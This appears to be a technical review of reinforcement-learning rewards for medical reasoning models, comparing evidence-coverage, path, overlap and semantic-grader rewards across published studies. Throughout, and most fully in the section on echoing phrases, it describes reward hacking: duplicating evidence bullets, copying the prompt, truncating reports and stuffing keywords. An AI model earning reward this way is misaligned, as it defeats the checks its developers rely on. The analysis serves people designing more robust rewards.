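| Answer (1 or 0) and path | 67.51% | 68.03% |
| Answer (0.1 or −1) and path | Not reported | 82.20% |
| All rewards | Not reported | 55.21% |

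The final reward raised accuracy by 11.34 points over supervised training. An answer reward alone raised it by 8.68 points, so the path reward added 2.66 points, or about 98 more correct answers.

The two rows that combine answer and path rewards make even this smaller gain uncertain. One row penalises wrong answers and the other doesn't, and Kansal and Jha credit the penalty for the difference between 68.03% and 82.20%. But GRPO should make the two rewards almost equivalent. Let *x* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first answer reward is *x*, and the second is 1.1*x* − 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the −1, so the only remaining difference is that a right answer is worth 1.1 instead of 1 relative to the path reward. In a group of two, this changes which output ranks higher only if the wrong output's path reward is between 1 and 1.1 higher than the right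 one's.

When the answer is the only reward, the factor of 1.1 cancels too, which fits the nearly identical accuracies of 79.46% and 79.54%. The 14-point difference with the path reward added needs another explanation. Training may have been unstable, or the code may differ from the published formula. The 68.03% could also be a copying error, because the same figure appears for a different reward in the results without supervised training. Kansal and Jha report a single accuracy for each reward and no repeated runs. If accuracy can vary by several points between runs, a gain of 2.66 points may be due to chance.

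In the runs without supervised training, all of which included an answer reward of 1 or 0, adding the path reward made the model less accurate at every training size. Accuracy fell by 1.85 points with 5,000 questions, 3.32 with 10,000 and 1.77 with the full set. Kansal and Jha infer that a model must learn the facts before it can benefit from a reward for combining them. Their inference is possible, but only one favourable run supports it.

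A path-only reward, which ignored the answer, raised accuracy by 8.43 points, almost as much as a reward for the answer itself. Covering the path may help the model reach the right option, or much of the gain may have come from something both runs shared. Supervised training had adjusted only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA, whereas GRPO updated the whole model. When Kansal and Jha limited GRPO to the LoRA weights, accuracy was 66.75%, lower than before GRPO. Some of the advantage over supervised training may therefore come from updating more of the model. A supervised run that also updated every weight would help to settle this.

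Kansal and Jha tried two other rewards for the trace. One measured word-set overlap with a reasoning trace from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the runs without supervised training, it did worse than the answer reward alone at every size. The other, meant to measure the quality of thinking, gave 50% of its credit for a trace longer than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. They found that this reward often led to reward hacking. Combining all the rewards reduced accuracy to 55.21%, below the untrained model's 64.98%.

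### How far the graph-based results carry over

The training and test questions came from the same graph and the same question-writing process, so a model that has learned how these questions relate to their paths has an advantage on the test. Kansal and Jha checked whether the model had simply memorised the test paths. Most test questions shared at least one fact with a training question, but only 1.0% shared a full chain of three. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared facts and 78.4% on those with three, so memorised chains don't explain the results.

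The shuffling test reordered the wrong options and apparently left the correct one in place, so it would not detect a model that had learned to favour a particular letter.

It is also doubtful that a question built from a five-step path takes five steps to answer. In one example from the test, a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, is struggling to eat enough during chemotherapy, and her oncologist is considering drugs to build muscle. The correct option is the risk that anabolic steroids pose to a fetus. The path behind the question runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, neither of which appears in the case or in the model's trace. A person who knows that anabolic steroids can cause birth defects can answer the question in one step. The model's trace also wrongly describes her as "not yet of childbearing age", but still reaches the correct option.

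Such questions could explain why the model did best on the longest paths, since more steps may simply take a path further from the patient's problem. Kansal and Jha evaluated their models only on ICD-Bench. A test on examination questions written by people would show whether the training helps beyond the graph.

The sample traces also go through the four options one by one. When the last concept on a path is the correct option, a trace like this gets credit for that option's words even if the model then chooses another answer. The path reward may therefore partly measure how thoroughly a trace repeats the options.

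### Referring back to the reasoning in Clinical-R1

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, also wanted to improve the reasoning as well as the answer, but they used no reference evidence. Their 3-billion-parameter model writes its reasoning in one tagged section and its conclusion in another. The first section contains an intuitive assessment followed by a more careful analysis. The reward is

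$$R=10\,r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{reasoning}}+0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning term is 1 if the output follows the required structure, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning section. The consistency term is the share of relevant tokens in the output, which discourages text in other languages.

The 0.5 reward for a conclusion that refers to the reasoning section is meant to make the reasoning more faithful and comprehensive. Gu and colleagues don't explain how their program detects such a reference. It may use string matching or another method, so *Clinical-R1* can't count as evidence for either strict matching or word overlap. In any case, the program compares the model's conclusion with the model's own reasoning, so a conclusion that cites an invented blood result from the reasoning section could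 still earn the 0.5.

The training questions came from MedQA. About half were used for supervised training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and the rest for reinforcement learning with five outputs per question. The comparison model had the same supervised training, followed by GRPO with rewards only for accuracy and general format. Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5, counted certain features in each trace. In the table, "findings cited" is the number of times a trace links a specific fact about the patient to a medical inference.

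| Test set | Measure | Untrained model | Ordinary GRPO | Clinical-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Accuracy | 41.95% | 51.07% | 53.07% |
| | Findings cited | 3.92 | 4.72 | 5.76 |
| | Accurate, relevant claims | 6.38 | 11.09 | 12.95 |
| | Unsupported claims | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA | Accuracy | 46.78% | 48.86% | 58.10% |
| | Findings cited | 1.42 | 2.31 | 5.47 |
| | Accurate, relevant claims | 4.66 | 7.66 | 9.15 |
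| | Unsupported claims | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MedXpertQA | Accuracy | 10.51% | 12.64% | 16.14% |
| | Findings cited | 3.61 | 4.42 | 5.15 |
| | Accurate, relevant claims | 6.25 | 12.07 | 10.66 |
| | Unsupported claims | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Clinical-R1 was more accurate than the ordinary GRPO model on all three sets and cited more findings. The largest gain in accuracy was on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions that neither model had trained on. But on the difficult MedXpertQA set, Clinical-R1 made fewer accurate claims than the GRPO model. Both trained models made more unsupported claims than the untrained one on every set.

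The judges counted features without adjusting for length. Gu and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO sharply shortened the model's responses, while their own reward left them longer. Longer traces have room for more findings and other claims, so length alone may explain some of the difference in counts. Counts per sentence would be more informative.

The study also can't show which part of the reward helped. The 0.5 points for referring back are about 4% of the maximum reward of 12, although they matter more when all the answers in a group are right. Clinical-R1 also had a different template from the comparison model, with instructions to separate intuition from analysis, and this might account for most of the improvement. Gu and colleagues did not train a version with the template but without the 0.5 points.

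One published case shows the intended improvement. A woman who was treated for breast cancer years earlier now has lymphoma, and the task is to identify the risk factor responsible. The ordinary GRPO model's response mentions her radiation therapy as a major risk, but its final answer is "previous breast cancer". Clinical-R1's response separates the earlier disease from its treatment and gives the correct answer, radiation therapy.

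### Looser and stricter matching in GRACE

The clearest comparison of a looser and a stricter reward comes from outside medicine. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and to recognise when the passages don't contain the answer. If the model considers the passages sufficient, it copies the key sentences into a marked evidence block and then answers. Otherwise it signals that it is relying on its own knowledge.

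A program scores the output in stages:

1. A correctly formatted output earns 0.5. Any other output earns 0, and scoring stops.
2. A correct decision about whether the passages are sufficient earns another 1. After a wrong decision, scoring stops.
3. If the passages are sufficient, the program adds a weighted sum of two ROUGE-L scores, one comparing the evidence block with the reference evidence and the other comparing the answer with the reference answer.

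Under ROUGE-L, a partly correct quotation still receives some reward. The program scores the evidence even when the final answer is wrong, as long as the decision in step 2 was right. Text outside the marked blocks, including any reasoning, does not affect the reward.

The team tested the models on HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia passages, and QASPER, which has questions about research papers. The overall score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 77.80% to 81.20% on HotpotQA and from 72.50% to 74.36% on QASPER. The QASPER improvement came entirely from recognising unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 42.23% to 74.90%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.83% to 74.25%. The QASPER gain therefore supports the reward in step 2 more than it supports the evidence reward.

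They also trained the Qwen3 model with exact match instead of ROUGE-L as the reward for both the evidence and the answer. The table gives the results on HotpotQA. A language model judged the answers, and evidence overlap is the ROUGE-L score of the evidence block.

| Measure | ROUGE-L reward | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence overlap with the reference | 70.36 | 21.82 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 91.55% | 92.57% |
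| Accuracy on unanswerable questions | 66.18% | 62.75% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.20% | 80.40% |

The model trained with the exact-match reward produced quotations that overlapped much less with the reference evidence than the ROUGE-L model's did, but its answers were about as accurate. The 0.8-point gap in overall accuracy amounts to only four questions out of 500, and the team had the resources to run each version only once. The evidence measure favours the ROUGE-L model, which was rewarded for the same score in training, but the drop of almost 50 points is too large to attribute to that alone.

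The likely cause is that exact matches were too rare to learn from. If the whole evidence block had to equal the reference, as "exact match" normally requires, one extra word would reduce its score to 0, and all eight outputs in a group could easily fail. An exact substring search ignores extra words around a span, and a short span is easier to reproduce than a full sentence. The *GRACE* result is therefore a reason not to use long sentences as evidence spans, but doesn't show that matching short spans would fail.

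A developer who checked only the accuracy of the answers would have rated the two models about equally, although one had largely stopped quoting the reference evidence.

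## How a model can earn the reward by echoing phrases

Evidence coverage depends on which strings appear in the trace, not on how the reasoning uses them. Writing more never lowers it, because matched spans stay matched. If the spans come from the prompt, the policy can reach full coverage by copying the prompt, without knowing which findings matter.

Echoing means repeating evidence phrases to collect reward without reasoning from them. It could take several forms in the heart failure case:

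| Form of echoing | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| Copying the record | The whole note, restated before the answer |
| Listing likely findings | A stock list of heart and lung findings, some of which happen to match |
| Repeating phrases | "NT-proBNP of 900 pg/mL", ten times |
| Quoting after the answer is settled | The diagnosis in the first line, then all four spans |
| Quoting and dismissing | "The ejection fraction of 60% rules out heart failure" |

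The last example is a clinical error, since this type of heart failure has a normal ejection fraction. An exact substring match rewards this error as much as the correct use of the same finding. Repeating a phrase earns nothing extra if the program counts each item once, as in the code above, but some rewards have counted every mention.

### Copying a 40-sentence note

Suppose four of a note's 40 sentences are the reference evidence. Precision is the share of quoted sentences that are reference evidence, and F1 combines it with recall, which is another name for coverage.

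| Sentences quoted | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| All 4 evidence sentences and 4 others | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 evidence sentences and 1 other | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 evidence sentence | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

The copied note ties for first place on coverage but comes last on F1. How much a score penalizes copying depends on its formula. The score used in *LongRLVR*, which gives more weight to coverage than F1 does, would give the copied note 0.36.

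F1 also changes when it pays to quote another sentence. If a trace quotes *m* sentences, *k* of them from a list of *n*, then

$$F_1=\frac{2k}{m+n}$$

Let *p* be the probability that the next sentence is on the list. Quoting it changes the expected score to 2(*k* + *p*)/(*m* + *n* + 1), which is an improvement only if

$$p>\frac{k}{m+n}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding a sentence to a trace raises its expected F1 only if the sentence's chance of matching is more than half the current F1, which is 37.5% for a trace with an F1 of 0.75. If the reward is coverage alone, any chance above zero is enough. But a random sentence from this note has a 10% chance of being evidence, so F1 still rewards adding random sentences while a policy's score is below 0.2, as it might be early in training.

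### What training has produced so far

The clearest medical example of echoing is repetition. In an early version of GLoC-EHR, Shin and Kim gave credit for every evidence bullet that their word-overlap matcher found in the patient's record. Outputs with ten or more duplicated bullets earned an average total reward of 0.63, compared with 0.15 for outputs with fewer than three. Duplicates raised the reward because the score was an average over bullets. A list with two supported and two unsupported bullets is 50% supported, but repeating one of the supported bullets eight more times raises that to 83%. Adly and colleagues saw similar repetition in Gazal-R1, although they rewarded length rather than evidence.

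The nearest example of listing likely findings is in *CoRe* (2026), which rewrites search queries for a video platform. Its policy learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The neural model that scored the rewrites had a mild bias towards shared words, so the broader wording received slightly higher scores. A medical policy could list common diagnoses in the same way, but this has not been shown with a string-matching reward.

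Copying can increase even when the reward depends on meaning. With its entailment-based reward, *MedAgent-R1* reached a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.34, compared with 0.26 after training on answers alone. In a manual check of 50 outputs, 78% combined several passages, so the model was not simply transcribing its sources. Quotation also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Shin and Kim found that general language models given the record as text, without further training, could achieve high evidence support by quoting it while predicting outcomes little better than chance.

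Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a keyword-coverage reward directly. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored the decision to answer or refuse, plus the words shared with a reference answer. A second version added credit for naming things visible in the image, using a prepared list of about 19 items per image:

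$$e=1.5\sqrt{\text{share of listed items named}}$$

Credit grows with the square root of the number of items named, so the first few mentions add the most, and naming one item out of 19 earns 23% of the full credit. The second version also penalised words found in neither the reference answer nor the image list. Both versions penalised length and repetition. A larger model then judged how often the trained models' responses showed reward hacking.

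| Model size (billion parameters) | Hacking rate without image keywords | Hacking rate with image keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The rate rose at every size, but by only 7 to 11 responses out of 320. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to superficial mentions of listed items. That is plausible, but the judge's instructions focused on needless refusals and generic answers, not keyword stuffing. The penalty for unlisted words may have caused the increase, since it could change the reward by up to 1.6 points, more than twice the 0.75 available for naming items. The result is a good reason to distrust keyword rewards, but it is weaker evidence that models echo phrases.

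The other two forms are expected rather than demonstrated. The Med-RLVR policy stated its answer before reasoning when only the answer earned a reward. If matching evidence also earned a reward, the policy could easily add the matching spans after its answer, but no published training run seems to have tested this. There also seems to be no documented case of a policy learning to quote findings only to dismiss them.

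*CEDAR-GRPO* rates evidence coverage as comparatively resistant to superficial optimisation. But this rating is an estimate used to choose the reward, rather than a result of training. It is doubtful for exact spans, because the policy can copy them from its prompt.

### Copying from long documents

Models copy heavily from long prompts even without a reward for it. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in seven models on arithmetic problems whose key facts were scattered through long, mostly irrelevant text. Its measure was the share of three-token runs in each reasoning trace that also occurred in the prompt. As the prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Much of the copying was in longer passages. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token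 runs in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also occurred in the prompt.

Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 55% to 64% of the time when less than 40% of its ten-token runs were copied. Above that level, accuracy dropped to 11%, then to zero as copying increased further. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. It is still unclear whether copying causes the errors, because a model that cannot find the relevant facts may copy more as it searches. Copying can also use up the token limit before the model answers, which happened in most of the traces with heavy copying from two smaller Qwen models.

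What the models copied also mattered. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and five of the other six models, correct traces drew more selectively on the relevant facts than incorrect ones did. Fang and colleagues therefore designed a reward called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), which pays for overlap with key evidence and penalises overlap with everything else in the prompt, the distractors:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,O_{\text{key}}-0.3\,O_{\text{dist}}$$

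*R*_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *O*_key is the share of the trace's three-token sequences that occur in the key evidence, and *O*_dist is the share that occur only in the distractors.

This is word overlap, not an exact search for whole spans, and it is not coverage either. *O*_key measures how much of the trace is evidence, not how much of the evidence is in the trace. Consider the 40-sentence note again, assuming that its sentences are equally long and share no three-token runs:

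- Copying the whole note changes the reward by 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9, or −0.26.
- Quoting the four evidence sentences and adding six sentences of original reasoning changes it by +0.04.
- Repeating one evidence sentence ten times changes it by +0.10, the maximum.

GEAR therefore penalises copying the record but, on paper, rewards repetition more than reasoning.

The team trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems, using a method closely related to GRPO. A program generated some of the problems along with their evidence labels. For the rest, a language model wrote questions about selected passages of web documents, so the team knew where the evidence was. The table gives average scores on four tests with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and five with prompts of up to 128,000.

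| Model | Reward | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| | Answer only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| | Answer and key evidence | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| | Full GEAR | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Before training | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| | Answer only | 80.6 | 75.3 |
| | Answer and key evidence | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| | Full GEAR | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Before training | 73.7 | 65.6 |
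| | Answer only | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| | Answer and key evidence | 78.5 | 71.2 |
| | Full GEAR | 82.3 | 76.2 |

In all six comparisons, full GEAR did best, and rewarding key evidence without penalising distractors did worse than rewarding the answer alone. The penalty on its own didn't work either, giving the 9-billion-parameter model an average of 72.0 on the shorter prompts. The weights also mattered, since that model scored about the same as with the answer reward alone when the reward and the penalty had equal weights of either 0.1 or 0.3.

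The effect on copying is clearest in the 35-billion-parameter model. On Ruler, a test of finding facts in long text, answer-only training produced traces averaging 2,808 tokens, with 35.7% of their three-token runs copied. Adding the evidence reward barely changed the copied share (36.6%) but doubled the average length to 5,727 tokens, so the model copied about twice as much text. Full GEAR reduced the copied share to 27.0% and the average length to 2,066 tokens.

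Fang and colleagues say that rewarding evidence alone encourages a model to copy from all parts of the prompt. But their formula should discourage copying distractors, because doing so lowers the share of the trace that matches the key evidence. The model may instead have quoted the same evidence repeatedly. The overlap figures for the trained models cover the whole prompt, so they don't establish which happened.

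These results are the best available evidence that rewarding overlap alone can backfire, but they come from long, general documents where most of the text is irrelevant. In a short medical case, most sentences may be relevant to the diagnosis, yet GEAR would treat any finding missing from the reference evidence as a distractor. In the heart failure case, quoting the unlisted finding "ankles are swollen" would lower the reward three times as much as quoting a listed finding would raise it.

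### Counting, caps and length limits

The easiest defence is to count each span once, which Shin and Kim adopted after seeing the duplicated bullets. This removes the reward for repetition, but a model can still earn the reward by copying the note, because the copy needs to contain each span only once.

Developers can also require a **minimum number of matches**. Kansal and Jha introduced their two-match bonus to discourage trivial matches. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) and *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) have similar rules, and both also withhold the evidence reward when the answer is wrong. A minimum reduces the reward for one lucky mention in a list of likely findings. But copying the note still meets the minimum easily, and genuine reasoning that matches only one item earns less.

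A cap on the evidence reward doesn't stop copying, because a policy that copies the note still earns the maximum. The cap also lets the policy omit a finding that may have been essential. The 1.5 cap in Kansal and Jha's formula has no effect, because full coverage earns 1.2 and the bonus adds 0.3, so the total never exceeds it.

Repetition penalties stop a model from repeating the same phrases in a loop. Adly and colleagues compare the number of distinct three-word runs with the total and deduct points if too many are repeats. A clinical note copied once contains few repeated runs, so copying it would not trigger the penalty. The penalty could also lower the score of a sound reasoning trace that works through four answer options in similar wording.

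Length penalties work better against copying, at least for long records. Shin and Kim deduct 0.0005 for each token beyond 768, up to 0.1. A copied hospital record would exceed that limit, but a typical examination case would fit within it. A tighter limit would leave less room for copying but also less for reasoning. Ignoring text beyond the limit is risky. *CoRe* did this, and its reward did not show that more and more outputs were running too long.

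A length penalty can apply to lists that are too short as well as too long. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to list the instructions another model has received, penalises lists that are more than 1.5 times or less than half as long as the reference. If the reference had four evidence items, this formula would deduct 0.15 for each item beyond six or short of two. A policy that listed all 40 sentences would lose 5.1 points, far more than the 1 point available for full coverage. The penalty depends on the reference list having the right number of items, which is doubtful when experts disagree about what an argument needs.

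### Precision and its side effects

A **precision term** directly discourages copying and listing because every irrelevant quotation lowers the score. However, the policy may then leave out too much.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a model trained with GRPO to write chest X-ray reports. One of the rewards was RadGraph-F1, which uses a program to extract findings and the relations between them from the model's report and a reference report, then computes F1 for the overlap. It therefore compares extracted concepts in a final report, not exact strings in a reasoning trace. Another reward, RadCliQ, combines RadGraph-F1 with other measures of clinical agreement and similarity in wording.

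| Measure | Before GRPO | RadGraph-F1 reward | RadCliQ reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average report length (characters) | 207 | 93 | 171 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 25.8 |
| Agreement on findings, pooled (CheXbert micro F1) | 49.0 | 34.1 | 57.0 |
| Agreement on findings, averaged by type (CheXbert macro F1) | 30.5 | 18.4 | 33.4 |
| Language-model score for clinical accuracy (GREEN) | 29.1 | 23.5 | 32.7 |
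| ROUGE-L | 26.0 | 22.8 | 29.9 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the reports to less than half their length. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, while all the other quality measures got worse. Gundersen and colleagues reasonably call this a strong sign of reward hacking. A short report can keep the statements most likely to match and omit the uncertain ones. The average by type fell by a larger proportion, which fits this explanation because that average gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

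Training on the combined reward improved RadGraph-F1 more than training on RadGraph-F1 alone. This may be partly because the RadGraph-F1 reward used a stricter version of the metric than the one in the table. But the result also suggests that the policy trained on RadGraph-F1 alone learned to write short reports when longer ones could have scored better.

Shin and Kim had the same problem with evidence lists. When they divided the evidence credit by the number of bullets alone, the average list shrank from 10.96 to 5.63 bullets over 1,880 training steps. Precision, weighted by how informative each finding was, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. But after about 1,100 steps, the number of distinct supported findings also began to fall, from 3.09 to 2.64. Their final formula therefore divides by at least four.

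With that change, GRPO reduced the share of unsupported bullets from 58% to 44% and raised the number of distinct supported findings from 3.92 to 4.16. A version trained without the evidence reward or a related training loss had 58% unsupported bullets and 3.66 distinct findings. The two versions predicted patients' outcomes about equally well. Each version came from a single training run.

Adding precision to the reward also makes incomplete reference evidence more harmful. Citing a good finding that the reference list lacks now lowers the score instead of leaving it unchanged, so the policy learns to omit such findings.

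### Limiting where evidence counts

With a **limited evidence section**, a developer could score only a marked block of quotations, such as up to six sentences from the 40-sentence note. Six sentences picked at random would have an average coverage of 0.15, compared with 1 for copying the whole note. The limit stops the policy from earning the reward by copying everything, but doesn't penalise a few reasonable extras. Placing the block before the reasoning also stops the policy from adding quotations after its answer. The drawback is that the policy can list good evidence and then ignore it.

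The rule about order fails if the policy can reveal its answer earlier. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to prevent this in medical question answering. Their reward is

$$R=R_{\text{binary}}-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

*R*_binary depends on the answer and its format. *P*_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section. *P*_answer is meant to catch answers leaked into that section. It uses embeddings to compare the section with phrases such as "the correct answer is", so it checks for similar meaning rather than exact wording. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. The reward doesn't cover evidence.

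Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested on 200 more, plus 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader examination set. A violation is a leaked answer or too much text before the reasoning section.

| Model | Version | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
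| | Trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| | Trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | Original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| | Trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| | Trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties helped Qwen2.5 on both MedQA and MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3.2, they reduced violations on MedQA, but violations rose and accuracy fell on MMLU-Pro. The same program set the penalties and counted the violations, so the models may partly have learned to avoid its trigger phrases.

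The study also provides little evidence about leaked answers. In a separate test with different thresholds, the model trained without penalties had excess text before the reasoning section in 13% of responses but leaked the answer in at most 1%. The penalties reduced these figures to 2% and zero, so almost all the improvement was in formatting.

Even a perfect leak detector would control only the point at which the policy writes its answer. The policy could still reach an answer through a shortcut and then write a plausible list of evidence. Detecting that requires changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

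### Hiding the spans

The policy doesn't normally see the list of reference evidence, but it can still copy the spans because they appear in the case. A stronger defence is to use **hidden spans**, strings that don't occur in the prompt, like the names in E-GRPO. In the heart failure case, a developer could replace the span "left atrial volume index of 42" with "enlarged left atrium", which the policy has to infer from the measurement.

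Hiding the evidence spans stops the policy from earning the reward by copying the record, but it can still list likely conclusions. A policy trained on many heart failure cases could write "enlarged left atrium" in all of them. Including some cases with a normal atrium, and penalising the phrase in those cases, would reduce the reward for guessing. Hiding the spans also leads to more false rejections, since a sound trace might say "left atrial enlargement" or "a dilated left atrium" instead.

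None of these defences reliably catches a finding that the policy quotes and then wrongly dismisses. The negation programs described earlier would probably miss a dismissal such as "the ejection fraction of 60% rules out heart failure". Penalising every dismissal would also penalise good diagnoses, which often explain why a finding doesn't matter. Telling a sound dismissal from a wrong one requires a grader that can judge meaning, but policies can learn to exploit those graders too.

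## How semantic graders score the same evidence

A semantic grader is a model that scores whether a text expresses or supports a meaning, whatever its wording. For the woman with heart failure, one evidence span is the phrase "exertional breathlessness" from her note. A developer might want a semantic grader so that a response can get credit for expressing the same meaning in other words.

- **Paraphrase:** "She gets short of breath when she exerts herself."
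- **Negation:** "She has no exertional breathlessness."

An exact substring match rejects the paraphrase, which is true, and accepts the negation, which is false. A lexical reward can check for negation, as Shin and Kim's matcher does, but the check only works for the phrases on its list.

Medical systems have used at least four kinds of semantic grader as rewards:

| Grader | What it compares | What it produces |
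|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Concepts in the trace with concepts in the reference evidence | A similarity score for each pair |
| Entailment model | A statement with a source text | Probabilities that the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither |
| Entailment tied to citations | Each claim with the sources it cites | A probability of support for each claim |
| Rubric | A step of reasoning with written criteria | Yes or no for each criterion |

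The embedding system described below has a list of reference evidence for each question, so it can measure how much of that evidence a trace covers. The other three have no such list. They check whether the reasoning is supported or well conducted, and a trace can pass while omitting a finding that the diagnosis needs.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two vectors *u* and *v* agree is their cosine similarity:

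$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. In practice, even unrelated texts often score well above 0.

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, used embeddings to compare a policy's reasoning with a reference argument. They took questions from MedQA and two collections of clinical cases, and kept those that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in fewer than half of 16 attempts. They then built a graph of the evidence for each question:

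1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an explanation of the answer. The team keeps the explanation only if it reaches the right answer.
2. Three other language models break the explanation into triples, such as "biopsy, confirms diagnosis of, invasive ductal carcinoma". A triple enters the graph if at least two of the models extract it.
3. A language model picks the concept in the graph that is closest to the correct answer. A program then works backwards from that concept and collects everything that leads to it.
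4. The program removes shortcuts. If the graph leads from A to B and from B to C, it deletes any direct link from A to C.

The team calls the result a critical evidence graph and built about 10,000 of them. They checked 1,000 of the explanations against evidence from the published case reports. The explanations contained 82% of that evidence on average, so the graphs probably have gaps too.

During training, a language model with about 120 billion parameters extracts triples from each of the policy's traces. The reasoning reward has three parts:

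- **Node coverage** (*N*) measures whether the trace contains the right concepts. For each concept in the reference graph, the program finds the most similar concept in the trace, and it averages these similarities.
- **Structural correctness** (*S*) is the share of reference triples that the trace reproduces. A triple counts if its two concepts and their relation are all similar enough to those of a triple in the trace.
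- **Chain completeness** (*K*) is the share of reference triples that belong to the largest connected group of reproduced triples. It falls when the trace contains the right facts but leaves them unconnected.

With *C* for a correct answer and *F* for correct formatting, each worth 1 or 0, the full reward is

$$R=0.6\,C+0.1\,F+0.3\,(0.5N+0.3S+0.2K)$$

Suppose the reference graph has four triples and the trace reproduces three of them, so *S* is 0.75. Two of those three share a concept and the third stands alone, so *K* is 0.5. If *N* is 0.9, the bracketed term is 0.775 and adds about 0.23 to the reward, compared with 0.6 for a right answer.

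The paraphrase about breathlessness should score well under this reward, because "short of breath" and "breathlessness" have similar embeddings. Mu and colleagues instruct the extracting model to put negation in the relation, so the negated sentence would give a triple like "patient, does not have, exertional breathlessness". Node coverage ignores relations, so it gives this false sentence the same credit as a true one. Structural correctness could penalize the error, but only if the program treats "does not have" as different enough from "has symptom". The paper does not give the similarity thresholds, so it is unclear how often this works.

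Node coverage also requires no minimum similarity. A trace that mentions chest pain but never breathlessness still gets some credit for breathlessness, because the two symptoms are related.

Requiring a minimum similarity would cause the opposite error, rejecting some valid matches. *EvidenceRL* uses embeddings to decide whether a predicted diagnosis matches a recorded one, with a minimum similarity of 0.80. On 24,896 pairs, a language-model judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches that the embeddings accepted, but the embeddings accepted only 58.0% of the matches that the judge recognised.

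Mu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reasoning written from the evidence graphs, then trained it with GRPO, using eight outputs per question.

| Test set | Original model | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.59% | 71.96% | 75.41% |
| MedBullets (examination questions) | 44.48% | 59.09% | 63.64% |
| MedCase (open-ended diagnosis) | 16.83% | 28.65% | 31.55% |
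| MMLU, health subjects | 73.00% | 80.44% | 81.18% |
| MMLU-Pro, health subjects | 51.71% | 57.82% | 62.22% |
| DiagnosisArena (cases from journals) | 35.63% | 47.54% | 50.16% |

Accuracy rose at both stages on every test, but supervised training produced most of the gain. GRPO added between 0.7 and 4.6 points, and part of that must come from the answer reward. Mu and colleagues report that GRPO without the reasoning reward gave only marginal gains over the supervised model.

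Removing chain completeness lowered accuracy more than removing either of the other two parts, although it has the smallest weight. Average accuracy fell by 1.97 points on the first three tests and 1.31 on the others. If that result is reliable, it supports rewarding connections between findings, which a list of strings cannot represent. But the paper's average for the full model on the first three tests is 1.7 points higher than the mean of the scores in the table, so a difference of this size may not be reliable.

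When the team replaced the critical evidence graphs with the full ones, performance collapsed. They suggest that too many signals stifle the model's exploration. A developer who lists evidence spans might have a similar problem if the list includes every fact in an explanation, not just those that lead to the answer.

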